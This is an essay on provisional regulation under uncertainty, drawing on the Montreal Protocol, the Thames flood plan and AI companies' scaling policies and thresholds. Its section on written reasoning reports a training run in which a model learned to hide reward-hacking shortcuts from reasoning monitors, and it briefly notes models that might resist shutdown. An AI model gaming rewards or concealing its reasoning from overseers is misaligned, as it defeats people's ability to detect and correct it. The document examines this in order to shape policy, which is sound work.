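Anthropic's 14-day wait is a limited measure with a stated purpose, and the company can lengthen or drop it once it sees what the testers find. Governments can treat many new technologies the same way. If they understand some part of the danger well enough to act on it, they don't have to settle how dangerous the technology is overall.

Officials understand a risk well enough to act provisionally when they can explain how the harm comes about, observe the steps, and run a test that could prove them wrong. The nitrogen bacterium's effect on streams meets these conditions. Rain dissolves surplus nitrate and carries it downhill, a cheap sensor can measure it in the water, and the environment ministry can compare streams that have an untreated strip beside them with streams that don't. Officials don't need to know how many fish will die across the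 province. The claim that the bacterium will upset the balance of the soil is too vague to act on in this way, because it doesn't specify which organisms would suffer or how, so no measurement could confirm or refute it.

Microbiologists understand gene transfer but not its effects. This partial understanding is enough to justify keeping the first plots away from wild relatives, which interrupts the transfer, but not to justify spraying a whole valley.

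### Writing a provisional measure

1. Limit the measure to what the mechanism supports. Nitrate in streams is a reason for strips beside streams, not for a ban on engineered microbes.

2. Record the assumptions. The ministry might assume that most nitrate leaves a field over the surface and that a ten-metre strip catches half of it.

3. Name the observations that would overturn them. Many fields have drainage pipes, which carry water under a strip and straight into the stream. If streams with strips contain as much nitrate as streams without, the officials should replace the strips instead of widening them.

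4. Set the triggers early enough. Suppose nitrate must stay below 50 milligrams per litre, it is rising by 4 a year, and farmers need two years to widen their strips. The trigger should then be 50 − (4 × 2), or 42.

5. Set a review date, and say what happens if nobody holds the review. If the rule lapses, its opponents only have to delay. If it continues, its supporters do.

6. Decide who may revise it. The company shouldn't have that power, and neither should an official whose budget depends on the rule.

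A trigger can also go off by mistake. If each monthly reading has a 2% chance of being falsely high, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts that to about 1%, provided the errors are unrelated, and delays a true alarm by only a month. The ministry should also set a reading at which the strips can be narrowed again, as American regulators found ways to relax their recombinant DNA rules. That reading should be far enough below the trigger that farmers aren't moving fences every season.

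### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a worrying idea about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

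Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Scientists could check each step, and within a few years instruments on balloons had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere.

The total harm was much harder to estimate. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The United States did not wait for a stable figure. In 1978 it banned most CFC spray cans, for which other propellants were already available, but still allowed CFCs in refrigerators. World CFC production fell for a while and then grew again as other uses expanded.

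Officials can use their understanding of how a technology causes harm to decide where to act, but not to set an upper limit on the harm. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. The chemists had been right about how CFCs destroy ozone, but the estimates based on that mechanism were far too low for Antarctica.

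Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. The negotiators relied on earlier research on ozone chemistry. Research flights over Antarctica that month found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, but these results came out shortly after the signing.

The first version of the protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and cut it by half by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. The 50% cut was a compromise, and it was too small to solve the problem. In the mid-1980s the amount of CFC-12, one of the most common types, was growing by roughly 4% a year. The gas lasts about a century, so about 1% of it disappeared each year, and new emissions must have been adding about 5%. Halving emissions would have reduced that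 addition to 2.5% and the growth to 1.5%. Emissions had to fall by 80% just to stop the growth.

The treaty's best feature was its procedure for correcting this. Governments had to reassess the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. Before each reassessment, they had to convene panels of experts on the science, the effects and the available technology. If governments could not reach consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of world consumption could impose them on everyone without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still needed an amendment that each country had to ratify.

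| Meeting | Rule for CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 |

In 2016 the parties also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products. These substitutes do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so the parties were correcting a side effect of replacing CFCs. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

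The monitoring had to continue long after the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Measurements in Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the discovery became public.

Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were favourable, because a small number of companies made most CFCs and several of them could profit from the substitutes. Even so, 13 years passed between the research linking CFCs to ozone depletion and the treaty. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It never defined reputable evidence, so it could decide for itself when to act. It announced its withdrawal only in March 1988, days after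 an international panel confirmed that ozone was declining.

### Thames Estuary 2100

London's flood planners knew that rising seas would make flooding worse, but not how quickly. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against storm surges, began operating in 1982. Planners at the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, later had to decide what should follow it. Their main estimate was that the sea would rise about 90 centimetres by 2100, but they also prepared for an extreme case of 2.7 metres. A new barrier designed for the extreme case might waste billions of pounds, while one designed for the main estimate might be too low.

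*Thames Estuary 2100*, the flood plan the government approved in 2012, leaves the choice between later measures open. It is the best-known example of adaptive pathways, a method in which planners set out several sequences of measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The planners worked out the water level at which each option would no longer be good enough. The early measures, such as repairing walls and raising some of them, are useful in every sequence. Later ones include modifying the existing Thames Barrier and building a new one further downstream. Robust decision-making can help planners find sequences that work in many futures, but a pathway also specifies when to switch.

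The rule for switching is the one the ministry used for nitrate:

Level at which to decide = level at which the defence fails − (rate of rise × years needed to build)

Suppose a sea defence can cope with a rise of 100 centimetres and its replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 4 millimetres a year, it will rise another 12 centimetres during those 30 years, so the government must decide by the time the rise reaches 88 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, it must decide by 55 centimetres. Waiting until 88 would then be far too late, because the sea would pass 100 centimetres eight years later. The planners therefore have to monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

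They track ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the walls and the number of times the barrier closes, and carry out a full review every ten years. After the first review, the agency in 2023 brought forward the deadline for raising defences upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, partly because closing the gates too often wears them out and leaves less time for maintenance. The agency also wants a decision by 2040 on what will replace or extend the barrier, so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

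The planners could wait only because they also asked local authorities to keep land free along the river. If developers built on every possible site, the planners would lose the choice. The method also depends on the harm developing slowly. Planners have decades of warning about sea level rise unless an ice sheet collapses much faster than expected, and London has more than a century of sea level records. Regulators of a technology that can change greatly within a year have much less time between the trigger and the threshold.

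### If-then commitments for AI

AI companies have tried something similar with if-then commitments, in which a measured capability triggers a safeguard. For example, if a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company must block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it. These commitments are attractive under deep uncertainty because people who disagree about when, or whether, a model will reach that point can still agree on what to do if one does.

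Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The early triggers partly worked, in that two companies chose caution while still in doubt. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, called ASL-3, in May 2025. It could not show that its new model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence.

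However, doubt about the level of risk became normal. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so nobody can argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company could apply its own safeguards despite the doubt, but it had hoped that reaching a threshold would also persuade governments and rivals to act, and ambiguous results persuade few people. Mengesha points to a similar effect in experiments where players must jointly pay enough to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold is, they stop contributing, even if they all want to cooperate.

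All three leading companies have revised their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

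Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment, implied by its earlier policy, to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to think it better than keeping a promise that the company would not have honoured. They note that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Many people hadn't understood it that way. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that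 openly breaking a commitment early shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. That is true, but a company that can drop a commitment before it becomes hard to keep has only predicted its own behaviour.

### What happened when a threshold was reached

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of changes, which together with Williams and Freund's account gives this history:

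| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds it |
| March 2025 | Splits it in two: doing an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | Replaces both with one: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| April 2026 | Revises how to judge whether a model meets it |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

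Under the July wording, one way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Two years' progress would then happen in one. If training normally becomes nine times more effective each year, at double speed it would become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

Measuring this has proved difficult. By February, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had far more data for its next review. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic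 risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. In the nine-times example, the gap between that factor and the line is the difference between making training 76 times more effective and 81 times. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart, so the exact line can't matter much. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed it by July.

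On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Acting on expectation makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. London makes flood decisions before the water arrives for the same reason. But Anthropic's forecasts are harder for the public to check than the level of the Thames, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, and its redactions kept METR from discussing some of the forecasts.

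The resulting safeguards are real but moderate. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. The policy would require a delay in a few situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. Otherwise, the company decides whether to pause. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, so the two companies are not yet reaching their triggers at the same time.

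Anthropic did declare its threshold met, which counts against the suspicion that companies will always redefine a threshold to avoid meeting it. But the declaration had milder consequences than it once would have. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold met, because a pause or very expensive safeguards would follow. A company that judges its own threshold can be honest more easily when little depends on the answer. To attach a severe consequence to a threshold, governments would have to let someone other than the company judge whether it has been met.

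### A narrow rule about written reasoning

Some mechanisms in AI are understood well enough to support a rule today. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

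*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model used words related to hacking 61% less, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any product, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

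If the 26% reflects a real increase, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model only by how often it used words related to cheating would have thought it had improved by more than half.

One small run would be weak evidence on its own, but researchers at OpenAI had seen the same effect in a deliberate experiment in March 2025. The mechanism is also easy to explain, and the comparison run tested it. Together, these reasons justify a narrow rule that developers should not let a model's training score depend on what it writes in its reasoning. A broader ban on penalising shortcuts doesn't follow, because developers can still penalise the action itself.

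The rule assumes that models do much of their important thinking in writing. If models start planning shortcuts without writing anything down, regulators should drop or replace the rule, since there would be no written reasoning about shortcuts left to protect. They could review it with each new generation of models by repeating Google's comparison. They should also require an automatic check before each training run, because good intentions are not enough. Google broke its own practice by mistake, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

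### How much evidence to demand

Few dangers from AI have evidence as direct as this. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written for a group of governments by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a capability may appear too suddenly for them to prepare.

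*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof is less neutral than it sounds. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more research on harms they had good reason to believe were real. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so a faulty answer on a benchmark gets more attention than a slow change in how societies work. If governments regulate only what researchers have already proved, they will neglect whole kinds of harm. The paper therefore recommends that the first regulations produce evidence, and it lists 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

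This criticism applies to the fourth rule too. A ministry that acts only on mechanisms it can state and test will protect streams from nitrate but may do nothing about a vaguer, larger harm. That is a reason to combine provisional action with contained trials and general preparation, and not to dismiss worries just because their mechanisms can't yet be stated and tested.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy, arguing in effect that its critics are attacking a bad version of it. They think evidence should guide which risks governments address and how, and that policy should speed up the collection of evidence. They propose encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers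 who look for flaws. In a 2025 report for California's governor, several of them and their coauthors write that evidence includes observed harm and also sound prediction, such as predicting what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without watching one explode there.

The two groups want many of the same laws, so a government can adopt most of those without deciding who is right. They disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives. Casper and his co-authors think delay usually helps the companies, while Bommasani and his colleagues worry more about rules that miss their target and then stay in force. The ozone case partly supports both views. Producers used uncertainty to delay, but negotiators could set a sensible first cut because scientists had spent 13 years measuring the chemistry.

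Measures that are more burdensome and harder to reverse should require stronger evidence. A plausible mechanism of harm should be enough to justify requiring incident reports, since each report takes an engineer a few hours and a legislature can abolish the requirement the next year. A ban on a whole class of models needs much stronger evidence, because it imposes a greater burden and the people it harms may never recover their losses. Demanding the same proof for both favours people who are content with the status quo.

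### How provisional measures go wrong

Sometimes nobody monitors the indicators. Mengesha warns that they need continuous funding and skilled staff, and that without these, monitoring is reduced to occasional checks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The safeguard had a trigger for switching it on but apparently no good test of whether it was still working.

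Safety test results can also be published too late for anyone outside the company to use them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of breaking promises it had made to governments in Seoul the year before. Google had called the first release experimental, but the public was already using the model and couldn't tell whether it had reached any of Google's thresholds.

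Legally required reviews often do not happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency must review its main air-quality standards every five years. It set its standard for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, after campaigners had sued and a court had imposed a deadline. The new limit was ten times stricter. A review date therefore needs someone with the right to enforce it, or a default outcome that disadvantages whoever is delaying the review.

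Even a rule with an expiry date can become permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Legislators may have had good reasons for some, but by then agencies had built their work around the powers, and anyone who wanted to remove them had to make the case for doing so. The ministry could make renewal harder by requiring officials who want to keep a rule to show what it has achieved, using measurements they chose when they wrote it.

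The most tempting mistake is to move a threshold when it is about to be reached. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't depend much on theft by employees. That may be right, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change any threshold that a seemingly harmless model technically crosses. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they wouldn't dare to make them strict, but he thinks they should have to make some real sacrifice before changing a rule in response to a pending event.

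Publishing changes helps, and Anthropic does that well. It posts marked-up copies of each version of its policy, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the company's own board approves it after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. People exposed to the risk have less reason than shareholders to be content with that arrangement.

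The ministry can avoid most of this by adding one line to its rule. Officials may tighten a trigger at any time, but a loosened trigger takes effect only after the next growing season and doesn't apply to any plot already close to the old limit. The delay makes the company lose a season if the science really has changed, but it also means that officials who only want to avoid acting on a worrying crop can't loosen the trigger until that crop has been harvested.
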